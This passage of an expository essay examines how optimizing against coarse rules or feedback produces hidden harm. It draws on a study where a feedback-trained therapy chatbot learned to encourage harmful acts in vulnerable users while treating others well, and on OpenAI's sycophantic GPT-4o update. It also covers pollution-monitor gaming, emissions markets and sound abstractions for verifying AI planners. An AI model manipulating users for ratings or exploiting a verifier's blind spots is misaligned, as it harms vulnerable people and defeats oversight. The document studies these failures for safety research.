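A small group can also consist of people who react differently to a system. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot trained to earn good ratings from its users. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in a few of them while treating the rest well.

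The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In the experiment on vulnerable minorities, the model acted as a therapy chatbot for simulated clients with problems such as gambling, drug use or violent anger. A second language model wrote the clients' profiles and opening messages. A third rated the chatbot's replies on a scale of 1 to 10, from each client's point of view.

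Williams and colleagues counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. They adjusted the chatbot to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. They then collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

Vulnerable clients, whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the therapist, gave high ratings when the chatbot approved of what they wanted to do, even if it was harmful. The other clients, whose profiles described them as independent, preferred compassionate replies that set boundaries. The chatbot could read the profiles but had no instruction to treat the two groups differently.

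Even when only 2 percent of clients were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group. Carroll explained in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, that it behaved appropriately or much as it had before training with the other 98 percent. In one comparison, Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbot two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife, changing only his character traits. The chatbot praised the independent man for recognising the harm his anger caused, but told the dependent man that his staff and family were to blame and that he should assert his dominance.

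The blog post *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which shares the paper's title, reports that the amount of harmful behaviour towards vulnerable clients hardly varied with their share of the population. The post suggests that the number of examples matters more than the share. For instance, a language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up far less than 5 percent of its training data.

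A limit on the average would have to be very strict to prevent this. If the chatbot harms the vulnerable 2 percent of clients in every conversation and harms no one else, only 2 percent of all conversations are harmful. Keeping the rate among vulnerable clients below 10 percent would require capping the overall rate at 0.2 percent, by the c ÷ s rule.

### Telling people apart

How well the chatbot can recognise vulnerable clients matters more than how many there are. Suppose that approving of a harmful plan raises the rating by g if the client is vulnerable and lowers it by l otherwise. Let p be the probability that a client is vulnerable, given everything the chatbot can read. Approval then improves the expected rating if

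p × g > (1 − p) × l

If nothing distinguishes the clients, p is 0.02 for all of them, and approval raises the expected rating only if g is more than 49 times as large as l. But a profile can raise p to nearly 1 for some clients and reduce it to nearly 0 for the rest. The chatbot can then improve its ratings from the first group by approving, without lowering its ratings from the second. When the chatbot can't tell users apart, a small minority in a large population is fairly safe, because the majority's ratings discourage harmful replies. The minority loses that protection once the chatbot can distinguish it.

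Follow-up experiments with equal numbers of vulnerable and other clients support this explanation. In one, both groups had identical profiles and opening messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable clients and 20 percent of those with the others. It often mistook one kind of client for the other, and some clients who would have preferred good advice received harmful replies.

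In another version, the profiles differed only in the client's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable clients and blue for the others. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the profiles described clients as gullible, perhaps because that description made it more careful. This makes it much harder to solve the problem by adding limits for particular groups, because a specification's author might think of protecting people with addictions but would have no reason to list people who like red.

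Withholding information about people can therefore help. Companies often train chatbots on ratings from paid annotators, and the chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer. Williams and colleagues point out that it can then exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators, such as a tendency to believe a confident but wrong answer. A chatbot with access to its users' earlier conversations has much more information to exploit.

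Standard tests did not reliably reveal the problem. On public benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter people and agree with them), Williams and colleagues found that the therapist chatbot scored about the same before and after training with a mixture of vulnerable and other clients. The benchmark questions lacked the cues that marked a client as vulnerable, so the chatbot responded as it would to other clients. Adding safety examples to the training data and screening out harmful conversations helped only in some settings, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

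The experiment shows that training can find and exploit a small group, but not how often real users reward a chatbot for harming them, because Williams and colleagues wrote that preference into the simulation. They argue that a small fraction of real users plausibly behave this way, since people like to hear that they are right and may rate a reply long before its bad effects appear. They also cite a user study by Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback taught language models to mislead human annotators. This is evidence that real ratings can reward deception, but the models in that study had no small group to single out.

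The measurements also have a weakness, because another language model classified the replies as harmful or harmless. For milder problems such as overspending, it counted encouragement as harmful only if the client was recognisably gullible. This could have exaggerated the difference between the two groups in the main experiment, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the chatbot recommended theft or heroin to some clients. Harmful behaviour also became much more common in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters after similar training, so the problem wasn't limited to Llama. All of these models are small and old by the standards of 2026.

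Williams and colleagues did not limit the average amount of harm, which is an important caveat for the relocation argument. The chatbot treated most clients well because doing so earned better ratings from them. Training created new harm in the minority of clients where it raised ratings, rather than moving harm there from the majority. This matches the condition that hidden harm grows only if it raises the score, and it shows that a small share of the population can supply enough of that reward.

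### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could pose a risk to mental health, and began withdrawing the update on April 28.

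As in the therapist experiment, the training used feedback from users. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI found this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the update's changes weakened the primary reward signal, and OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

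Favourable averages then helped the update pass the company's checks. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, tests before release didn't catch the problem, although some testers felt that the model was slightly "off". OpenAI had asked them to judge tone and style but hadn't given them explicit instructions about sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different samples of users, and the good results persuaded it to release the update.

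This is good evidence that a measure of overall satisfaction can improve while a model becomes less safe. It provides little evidence that the model singled out vulnerable people, because users complained about a general change in its manner. Flattery is also easier to notice when a model flatters everyone than when it flatters 2 percent of its users.

Harm can still be concentrated even if a model treats everyone alike. Encouragement to act on impulse may be harmless to someone choosing a holiday but very harmful to someone in a mental health crisis. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* quotes the company's admission that many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. So the people most at risk from the update were using the chatbot in a way that OpenAI had paid less attention to.

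ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had seriously harmed one in ten thousand of them, it would have harmed 50,000 people. Even if all 50,000 had changed their rating from the best possible to the worst, the average would have moved by a hundredth of a percent of the scale. And some of them might have given a thumbs-up, as the vulnerable clients did in the experiment.

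The best-known examples of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback, a possible pattern that Williams and colleagues had noticed. One involved a man who wanted to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and another a man who died by suicide. These cases are consistent with what the simulated therapist learned to do. But a few widely reported cases can't show how much the training contributed, because chatbots may also encourage such harm without it. To measure its contribution, researchers would need to compare rates of harm among vulnerable users before and after such training.

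## Evidence from engineering, pollution control and finance

Engineers and regulators relied on coarse models and rules long before chatbots existed. In a few cases, researchers have measured what happened to the details those models and rules left out. The effects range from a complete failure of the model to changes too small to detect.

### Checkerboards in structural design

Engineers use topology optimization to decide where a machine part or beam should have material and where it should have holes. They divide the design area into a mesh of small elements, often squares, and cap the total amount of material. A program then searches for the layout that deforms least under a given load. Early programs often filled whole regions with alternating solid and empty squares. *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998) reports that engineers at first took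 these checkerboards for some sort of optimal microstructure. *Checkerboard patterns in layout optimization* (Díaz and Sigmund, 1995) compared them with evenly spread material and concluded that their stiffness was an artefact of the mesh.

The simplest square element, with one node at each corner, shows how the error arises:

1. The program calculates movement only at the nodes and interpolates everywhere else.
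2. In a checkerboard, solid squares touch each other only at their corners. In the mesh, two such squares share a node, so they have to move together there and can pass force through it.
3. Suppose that the whole pattern stretches evenly. Each solid square then pulls on its corners, and at every node the two solid squares pull equally hard in opposite directions. The forces balance, so no square can relax.
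4. Half the area is solid and fully stretched. The calculated stiffness is therefore half that of a solid sheet, in every direction.
5. Two real squares that meet at a point have no width of material there to carry a force. The true stiffness is practically zero.

The way stiffness is calculated also favours the checkerboard pattern. Most programs let an element have a density ρ between 0 and 1 while they search, and set its stiffness to ρᵖ times that of solid material. When p is above 1, intermediate densities give less stiffness per unit of material, which pushes the design towards plain solid and plain void. With p = 3, an even sheet of half density has a calculated stiffness of (½)³ = ⅛. A checkerboard uses the same amount of material and has a calculated stiffness of ½, four times as much. With p = 1, the even sheet also has a calculated stiffness of ½, so the checkerboard has no advantage.

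Elements with eight or nine nodes describe the movement in more detail and prevent most checkerboards, but they take much more computing time. In one of Díaz and Sigmund's examples, they prevented checkerboards only if p was below 2.29.

The program here has a separate variable for every square, but it fails because its world model is too coarse to calculate what those variables do. In the district example, the planner could tell the exposures apart, but the specification added them up. The result is much the same for the relocation argument, because the error is greatest for one particular arrangement and the search covers large parts of the design with it.

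### Confining designs to what the mesh resolves

Refining the mesh doesn't solve the problem, because the search then adds detail at the finer scale. When Sigmund and Petersson refined the mesh for a standard test beam from 600 elements to 5,400, they hoped to see the same structure more sharply, but got a much more detailed one with a different layout. Adding more holes while keeping the amount of material the same generally makes a structure more efficient, so the idealized problem has no best solution, only a series of ever finer designs. Unlike the stiffness of a checkerboard, this gain is real in theory, but a workshop can't make structures that fine.

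The most popular remedy is a filter. At each step, the program calculates how much the objective would change if each element got a little more material, a number called its sensitivity. The filter replaces the sensitivity of element k with a weighted average over its neighbourhood:

filtered sensitivity of k = Σ Hᵢ ρᵢ sᵢ ÷ (ρₖ Σ Hᵢ), with Hᵢ = r − distance from k to i

Here sᵢ is the original sensitivity of element i, and the sums run over all elements within a distance r of element k. If r is 1.5 element widths, the weights Hᵢ are 1.5 for the element itself, 0.5 for each of the four neighbours that share an edge with it, and about 0.09 for each of the four corner neighbours. Making an element solid then brings little benefit when the elements beside it are empty. The filter has no effect as r shrinks towards zero, and it spreads the material evenly over the whole design as r grows without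 limit. Between these extremes, r sets a minimum width for bars, which engineers can match to what their machines can make.

The filter restricts the search to designs for which the model is adequate, but it doesn't make the model more accurate for corner contacts. It was an unproven rule of thumb when Sigmund and Petersson wrote. Bourdin (2001), in *Filters in topology optimization*, later studied a version that averages the densities themselves, and proved that the problem then has solutions and that calculations on a mesh converge.

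Two of the alternatives resemble the choice between a regional cap and a cap for each district. Engineers can limit the total length of all edges, which takes one extra constraint but still allows very thin bars in places. They can also limit how fast density changes at every point. This removes thin bars but adds up to two constraints per element, or 10,800 for the finer beam, and Sigmund and Petersson considered it too slow for practical work. They also warn against smoothing the finished picture, as many commercial programs did automatically, because this hides the checkerboard without correcting the faulty calculation.

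### Pollution on unwatched days

A rule can also be coarse in time. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particle pollution in the air, and counties that exceed the limits face expensive restrictions on factories and may lose federal money for roads. Many monitoring sites measured particles only every sixth day to save money. According to the agency, this cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily measurement. The agency published the calendar in advance, so everyone knew which days would count.

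Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements of 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013 to compare particle levels on monitored and unmonitored days. Levels were flat across the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the sixth, monitored day. The gap averaged 1.6 percent, about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

Several checks make the gap hard to explain in any other way. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants that mostly followed the same calendar but had no legal standard attached. At 490 sites that eventually closed, the gap was about 2.1 percent before closure and disappeared afterwards.

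The gap depended strongly on incentives. It exceeded 7 percent when the previous month's readings had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time, but there was no gap when readings were far below the limit. If the satellite percentages also apply to readings on the ground, a county that sustained a 7 percent gap could record an average of 15.0 while its true average was about 15.9.

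This is good evidence that people exploit what a rule doesn't measure, but not that they moved pollution from monitored days to unmonitored ones. After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had been making an extra effort to pollute less on monitored days. That effort made residents' air slightly cleaner, and the harm was that the readings made the air look cleaner than it was.

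Local governments seem to have helped. When they expect bad air, they issue warnings asking residents to drive less and save energy, and Zou found that they were 10 percent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The difference amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings studied. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou looked for a cruder method, switching off a monitor when pollution is high. They tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. At one monitor in Jersey City, the sampling rate fell by a third on days with pollution alerts.

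At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3 percent and Zou couldn't distinguish it from zero, although there were signs of gaming at those with no daily monitor nearby. Measuring every third day instead of every sixth thus removed most of the effect, even though two days in three were still unmonitored.

### A cap on the total and the neighbourhoods under it

Emissions trading comes closest to the example of the hundred districts. A regulator caps the total emissions of many facilities and issues permits that add up to the cap. Facilities that can cut emissions cheaply sell permits to those that can't, and nobody decides in advance where the cuts will happen.

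California has run such a market for greenhouse gases since 2013. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it is emitted, but burning fuel also releases particles and nitrogen oxides that harm people nearby. *Carbon trading, co-pollutants, and environmental equity* (Cushing, Blaustein-Rejto and colleagues, 2018) reports that a 1 percent change in a facility's greenhouse gas emissions was associated with a change of about 0.66 percent in its fine particle emissions. Local air quality therefore depends a good deal on which facilities cut their emissions.

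Cushing and colleagues compared emissions in 2011 and 2012, before trading began, with those from 2013 to 2015. Average emissions rose at 52 percent of facilities. Of the census areas where nearby greenhouse gas emissions rose, 47 percent met the state's definition of a disadvantaged community, compared with 31 percent of those where emissions fell. The share was 54 percent where fine particle emissions also rose.

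The state's total emissions still fell, mostly because companies bought less carbon-intensive electricity from outside California. Companies could also meet up to 8 percent of their obligation with offsets, which are credits for reductions elsewhere, such as in forestry. Three quarters of the offsets they used came from other states. The cap fell by only 3 to 3.5 percent a year, so companies could in principle have used offsets to meet each year's reduction without cutting emissions in California.

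RECLAIM, an older market in southern California, gave a different result. In 1994 it replaced more than 40 prescriptive rules for nitrogen oxides at 392 facilities. *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?* (Fowlie, Holland and Mansur, 2011) matched these facilities with similar ones elsewhere in California still under prescriptive rules. Emissions at the RECLAIM facilities fell by about 20 percent relative to the matched ones, and the change didn't vary significantly with the income or ethnicity of the neighbourhood. A strong shift of pollution towards poor areas should have been visible in this comparison, though the result doesn't prove that every neighbourhood gained equally.

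Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2020), in *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?*, also studied the carbon market, comparing the facilities it covered with facilities whose past emissions were too low for the programme to cover them. They estimated how much the market had changed emissions, then used a model of wind and weather, with over two million pollution paths, to estimate whose exposure had changed. By their estimate, the market reduced fine particles from the average facility by about 5 percent a year between 2012 and 2017. The gap in exposure between disadvantaged and other areas had been widening before 2013. It then narrowed by 6 to 10 percent a year, depending on the pollutant, and by 2017 had returned to roughly its 2008 level.

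### Why the Californian studies disagree

| Study | Comparison | Measure of who is affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cushing and colleagues | The same facilities before and after trading began | People within 2.5 miles | Increases were more common in disadvantaged areas |
| Fowlie and colleagues | Similar facilities outside the market | Neighbourhoods of the facilities | No significant difference between neighbourhoods |
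| Hernandez-Cortes and Meng | Smaller emitters outside the market | Areas downwind, from a dispersal model | The gap narrowed |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compares emissions with. Suppose a growing economy would have raised a cement plant's emissions by 10 percent, but the price of permits kept the increase to 4 percent. Cushing and colleagues would count this as an increase, while Hernandez-Cortes and Meng would count it as a reduction because emissions rose less than they would have without the market. Residents experienced the 4 percent increase, but the comparison with no market is the one that bears on whether the cap moved pollution towards them.

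The studies also cover different facilities and places. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng excluded power plants, refineries and other facilities subject to additional climate rules, because they couldn't tell which rule had caused a change. This makes their estimate easier to attribute to the carbon market, but the remaining facilities produce only 5 percent of the state's reported greenhouse gases. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng also found that their results became unstable when they replaced the dispersal model with circles around each facility, which is close to how Cushing and colleagues assigned pollution to people. RECLAIM also capped the harmful pollutant itself, while the carbon market affects it only indirectly.

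There is good evidence that the gap stopped widening, but the evidence that it narrowed is weaker than the headline suggests. For fine particles, the change in trend after 2013 is statistically clear, but the downward trend that followed can't be statistically distinguished from a flat line.

A more serious problem is that trading could have concentrated pollution at a few plants and the main model would miss it, because the model applies one average change in trend to all regulated facilities. If every facility cuts its emissions by the same percentage, any exposure gap those facilities create shrinks by about that percentage, wherever they are. *Not So Clear*, a critique updated in July 2023, makes this objection and adds that the results shift when the sample includes only facilities with data from both before and after the cap. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng did try a version in which the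 change depended on a facility's size, and it made little difference to the gap, but facilities also differ in many other ways.

Later work hasn't settled the question. USC Dornsife (2023) found that pollution from the market's facilities fell in nearly all comparisons for disadvantaged communities, but by less than in other areas with such facilities. *Benefits and Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Limits on Disadvantaged Communities*, from the state's environmental health hazard office (OEHHA), concludes that disadvantaged communities benefited most, though a wide gap remains. Sheriff's *California's GHG Cap-and-Trade Program and the Equity of Air Toxic Releases* found no disproportionate rise in toxic air pollutants upwind of minority communities. CalEPA's *Environmental Justice Options in California's Cap and Trade Program* (2025) still describes the causal question as inherently challenging,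 because several climate policies took effect at the same time. Most of these studies agree that pollution from the capped facilities fell in poor areas too, but they disagree about whether it fell by more or by less than elsewhere.

### Trading that moves pollution without aiming it

The newest study offers an explanation of why the effects are so hard to find. *Benefits, Costs, and Distributional Outcomes in an Environmental Market* (Deschenes and Weber, 2025) examined a market for nitrogen oxide emissions that covered power plants in the eastern United States each summer from 2003 to 2008. It estimated how much the market reduced each generating unit's emissions, and how much damage a tonne from that unit does to people downwind. It then simulated a rule that achieved the same total reduction by requiring every coal unit to cut its emissions by an equal share.

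The market moved pollution around. Coal units cut their emissions by an average of 112 tons a month, but the changes ranged from a reduction of 1,038 tons to an increase of 165. Yet air quality improved about as much as it would have under equal cuts, both overall and for each demographic group, and at a sixth of the cost. The benefits were similar because a unit's cost of cutting emissions was barely related to the damage those emissions do. Plants bought or sold permits according to their equipment, which was largely unrelated to the income of the people downwind.

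This is the case in which the optimizer gains nothing from hidden harm. The cap didn't restrict where plants could pollute, and the plants used that freedom, but their objective didn't favour places where the harm would be worse. Unlike the planner in the district example, real power plants also face rising costs and limited capacity, so pollution doesn't all end up in one place.

The market treated demographic groups fairly on the whole, but that does little to help someone who lives beside the unit that added 165 tons a month. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng likewise found that the gap widened in a few disadvantaged areas of Los Angeles County.

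### Risk inside a rating class

In finance, firms can often profit directly from the freedom a coarse rule leaves them. American insurance companies must hold capital as a buffer against losses on the bonds they own. In the years that Becker and Ivashina (2015) studied in *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market*, the required amount depended on which of a few broad credit-rating classes each bond fell into. The safest class ran from AAA down to A, so an insurer needed the same capital for any bond within that range.

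Insurers preferred highly rated bonds, as regulators intended. But among bonds with the same rating, they consistently favoured those with higher yields and a higher market price for default insurance. This tendency was strongest during economic expansions and among insurers that were poorly governed or had little capital to spare. The bonds they bought didn't perform better afterwards, though their returns were more volatile.

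Both sides of the dispute can use this result. The coarse limit worked at its own scale, keeping insurers mostly in safe classes. Within each class, however, insurers moved in the direction that the relocation argument predicts. A bond's yield largely compensates investors for its risk, so an investor who looks for the highest yield at a given rating will tend to find the most risk that the rating doesn't capture. Permit prices are not linked in this way to the health of people living next to a power plant.

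### A limit on the probability of a loss

Banks and funds often limit their value at risk, which means keeping the probability of a loss beyond some size below a set level. This restricts how often such losses occur but not how large they are. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, proved that an investor who plans optimally under such a limit can have larger losses in the worst states than one with no limit.

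In a small example, an investor has 100 to spend on claims that each pay 1 in a single state of the market, and wants to maximize the expected logarithm of final wealth. The limit requires final wealth of at least 80 with 99 percent probability.

| State of the market | Probability | Price of a claim | Final wealth without the limit | Final wealth with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 0.72 | 125 | 112.6 |
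| Bad | 9% | 0.225 | 40 | 80 |
| Worst | 1% | 0.055 | 18.2 | 16.4 |

Without the limit, this investor does best by spending on each state in proportion to its probability, which means 90, 9 and 1. That breaks the limit, because wealth falls below 80 in both the bad and the worst state. The cheapest way to comply is to buy 80 claims on the bad state for 18 and let wealth stay below 80 only in the worst state. That state accounts for the permitted 1 percent, and protection there costs the most relative to probability. The remaining 82 is split between the other two states in the same 90 to 1 ratio as before, so spending on the worst state falls from 1 to 0.90.

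The limit does what it was written to do, cutting the probability of falling below 80 from 10 percent to 1 percent. But the investor funds this protection partly with money that would have reduced the loss in the worst case, and so has a tenth less left if that case occurs. Basak and Shapiro's model, which has a continuous range of states, also protects the investor in moderately bad states but not in the worst ones. They also found that investors under the limit often choose a larger exposure to risky assets than they otherwise would.

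Their result is a theorem about an ideal investor and doesn't measure what banks do. But it is the purest example of relocation among these cases, because the limit itself makes the hidden harm worse, whereas pollution on unmonitored days stayed roughly where it would have been anyway.

### What separates large effects from small ones

| Setting | What the rule or model missed | Size of the effect |
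|---|---|---|
| Structural design on a coarse mesh | Weakness where squares meet at corners | Calculated stiffness half that of solid material, true stiffness about zero |
| Particle monitors running every sixth day | Pollution on the other five days | 1.6 percent on average, above 7 percent after a month over the limit |
| Particle monitors running every third day | Pollution on the other two days | Below 0.3 percent, not distinguishable from zero |
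| RECLAIM | Location of emissions | No significant difference between neighbourhoods |
| California's carbon market | Location of accompanying pollutants | Disputed, including its direction |
| Eastern market for nitrogen oxides | Location of emissions | About the same for each group as under equal cuts |
| Insurers' bond portfolios | Differences in risk within a rating | A consistent lean towards riskier bonds |

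These figures measure different things, so only their rough order is meaningful. That order fits the condition that hidden harm must raise the score. In a checkerboard, the bad detail itself raises the score, and with p = 3 it scores four times as well as the alternative without it. Insurers earn extra yield for the risk that the rating leaves out. A county gains from low readings only when it is close to the limit, which is when Zou found the large gaps. Permit traders gain nothing from a neighbourhood's poverty as such.

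How easily harm can be moved also matters. A mesh optimizer can change any square at will, and an insurer can replace one bond with another in an afternoon, but air quality depends on thousands of factories and drivers, and no one controls them all. In Zou's data, a concentration of wood product manufacturers was among the best predictors of a large gap. These manufacturers pollute heavily and often run below full capacity, so they can shift production by a day or two. Measuring every third day instead of every sixth doubles the number of days on which someone has to reduce pollution.

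The role of detection is harder to judge. The average gap stayed small even though no one at the EPA was comparing monitored days with satellite data, so fear of discovery can't be the main reason it stayed small. Insurers leaned towards riskier bonds even though regulators could look up every bond they held, because the capital rule did not penalize them for those holdings. Detection restrains an optimizer only if it has consequences, as it did in southern California. The price of permits there rose from about $2,000 a ton in January 2000 to over $120,000 in March 2001, while power producers emitted more than their permits allowed. Regulators then took 14 producers out of the market and ordered them to install better equipment.

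### Firms and meshes as a guide to AI planners

A mesh optimizer is the closer match to the planner in the relocation argument. It searches using the world model itself, can change details without penalty, and responds only to its objective. It is also a fairly weak optimizer. Sigmund and Petersson describe methods that settle into the nearest local optimum and can produce drastically different designs after a small change in the settings. These methods still produce checkerboards, which suggests that even a weak optimizer can find a large, systematic error in its model.

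But an engineer can recognize a checkerboard at a glance and recalculate the design on a finer mesh. A similar flaw in a plan for a power grid or a city would not be visible in this way, and there may be no finer model to check it with. However, an AI system that acts through people and institutions would rarely control every detail of the outcome as directly as a program controls 5,400 squares.

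Firms and local governments face frictions that an AI planner might not. A county has to persuade its polluters to hold back on monitored days, while a single system that scheduled production for all of them could do it every time. I would therefore be surprised if its gap were as small as 1.6 percent under the same monitoring rule.

The risk of a fine or a scandal also restrains managers, but it affects a planner's choices only if the planner's objective or specification includes it.

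A more skilled planner wouldn't increase every effect. In the eastern market, it would find cheaper ways to cut pollution, but it would have no more reason than the power companies had to send pollution towards any particular group. It would have a reason if harming one group lowered its costs. For example, if residents of poor areas complained or sued less often, a planner that counted the expense of complaints would save money by polluting there, and it could estimate the saving for every street.

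The selection of cases also limits what they can show about AI systems. Researchers tend to look for gaming where they already suspect it, which makes effects seem more common than they are. They can measure a hidden effect only with a second source of information, such as a satellite, a dispersal model or the market price of default insurance. Without one, even a large effect would be missing from the table.

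## Can a coarse model cover every hidden sub-state?

Zou could measure the pollution on unwatched days because a satellite had recorded it. A verifier has no such record because it checks a plan before anyone carries it out, and it can't look up details that its world model lacks. But if the model allows for every sub-state that a coarse value could represent, the verifier can assume that each plan leads to the most dangerous one. A planner then can't get a harmful plan approved by relying on a detail the model leaves out.

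### Sound abstraction

A coarse model is a sound abstraction if it allows everything the detailed system can do, even if it also allows things the system can't do. Nora Ammann, who directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This prediction can be right without being exact, and it is enough to prove that a component with a melting point of 80 degrees won't melt.

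Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal definition. Let f be the dynamics of the detailed system, which give the probabilities of the next state from each detailed state. An abstraction consists of:

- a set of abstract states;
- a relation a, which links detailed states to abstract ones;
- abstract dynamics g, which give the probabilities of the next abstract state.

The abstraction is sound if

(f, then a) ⪯ (a, then g)

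On the left, the system takes a real step, then *a* translates the result into abstract terms. On the right, *a* translates the starting state, then the abstract model takes the step. The symbol ⪯ means, roughly, that the right side allows everything the left side does.

In this definition, a can link one detailed state to several abstract ones, which leaves room for uncertainty. It is simpler to give each detailed state a single coarse value h(d), as in the traffic light example, and let the abstract model allow several next steps. Soundness then requires that whenever the detailed system can move from d to e, the abstract model allows a move from h(d) to h(e). A proof about the coarse model then carries over to the real system:

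1. The real system starts in some state d₀, and the abstract model starts in h(d₀).
2. If the real system moves to d₁, soundness ensures that the abstract model allows a move to h(d₁).
3. The same holds at every later step, so each real history has a counterpart in the abstract model.
4. If the verifier proves that no abstract history contains a crash, no real history contains one either.

The last step assumes that the coarse values show whether a crash has happened. The argument also works in only one direction, because an abstract history with a crash may have no real counterpart. A sound model can therefore raise false alarms.

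Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, with no model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. Level 4 requires a model formally verified as a sound abstraction of fundamental physics. Their definition of a guaranteed-safe system is less strict, requiring the world model to cover all relevant effects but to overapproximate them conservatively only "if feasible".

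### A lorry with a lopsided load

Suppose a planner decides how a depot loads its lorries, using a world model that tracks the total weight of each load but not how the weight is distributed. Every lorry carries 20 tonnes, and this coarse value covers two sub-states, balanced and lopsided. A lorry with a balanced load always arrives, and one with a lopsided load tips over at the first bend. Loaders usually balance the weight, so only 1 percent of lorries have left with lopsided loads. The specification allows a crash probability of at most 2 percent per trip.

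A model fitted to past trips gives a 20-tonne lorry a 1 percent chance of crashing, which is an accurate summary of those trips. But suppose loading from one side saves 20 minutes and the planner's objective rewards speed, so the planner has every lorry loaded that way. The verifier approves the plan because the model still gives a risk of 1 percent, and every lorry tips over.

If q is the chance that a load is lopsided, the chance of a crash is

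q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

The averaging model fixes q at 0.01, but q depends on the plan. The only outcome the model allows is a mixture of 99 percent arrivals and 1 percent crashes. Neither sub-state behaves like that, so the model isn't a sound abstraction.

A sound model with the same coarse variable allows a 20-tonne lorry either to arrive or to crash, without assigning probabilities. The verifier has to count the worst possibility, so it rejects the plan:

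| Plan | True chance of a crash | Averaging model | Sound model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load as usual | 1% | 1%, passes | Up to 100%, fails |
| Load every lorry from one side | 100% | 1%, passes | Up to 100%, fails |
| Balance every load | 0% | 1%, passes | Up to 100%, fails |

The relocation argument assumed that the verifier approves a careless plan because the plan has the same coarse values as a careful one. With a sound model, the verifier still treats the two plans alike, but it rejects both. The depot is safe from the planner, but the depot can't send out any 20-tonne lorries until someone adds a variable for balance to the model.

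### Intervals of probability

A model can also give a range of probabilities, which is less drastic than allowing everything. A Markov decision process is a model that lists the states of a system, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state. An interval Markov decision process replaces each probability with a lower and an upper bound. The verifier then calculates the worst case, as if an opponent chose the probabilities at every step, limited only by the bounds and the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1.

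Suppose the depot installs scales under both sides of its exit ramp, and staff rebalance every load the scales flag. The scales miss at most one lopsided load in 50, whatever the planner does. The chance of a crash is now between 0 and 2 percent per trip, so the verifier can approve the plan. The planner still gains from loading every lorry from one side, which could push the true risk up to 2 percent. When an optimizer benefits from the hidden detail, the true risk is therefore likely to be near the top of the interval.

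The source of the bounds matters more than their width. They must cover every plan available to the planner, including plans that nobody has tried. A statistician might estimate from a long record of past trips that the crash rate lies between 0.8 and 1.2 percent, but this interval would be unsound because it describes lorries whose loaders usually balanced the weight. The scales provide a bound that covers every plan because they physically limit the planner's influence.

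As with errors in the world model, small risks add up over many steps. At 2 percent per trip, the upper bound on crash risk is about 18 percent over ten trips and about 87 percent over a hundred. To keep the total for a hundred trips below 1 percent, the bound for each trip must be about one in ten thousand.

Bounds also widen when a calculation ignores how quantities are related. Suppose two districts have 10 units of pollution each, and a plan moves x units from the first to the second, with x between 0 and 10. The first district ends with 0 to 10 units and the second with 10 to 20. A verifier that adds these intervals gets a total between 10 and 30, although the total is always 20. Under a cap of 25, it would reject a plan that can't break the cap. More careful methods account for x being the same in both districts, but they take more computation.

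Some methods avoid tracing every possible history. They look for a function V that assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions:

- V is never negative;
- V is at least 1 in any state where a crash has happened;
- the expected value of V never rises, whichever probabilities within the intervals turn out to be true.

The chance of ever reaching a crash is then at most the value of V in the starting state. For a lorry with n trips left, V can be 0.02n before a crash and 1 after it. With ten trips left, V starts at 0.2, and its expected value after the next trip is at most 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.18 = 0.1964, which is lower. The risk over ten trips is therefore at most 20 percent, slightly above the 18 percent from the full calculation. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a team at the University of Birmingham that works on such functions, called supermartingale certificates.

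### Harms that the specification doesn't express

The specification in the lorry example limits crashes, and only their cause is hidden. A sound model accounts for hidden causes because it covers every way the world might change. It doesn't protect against a harm that the specification's variables don't express.

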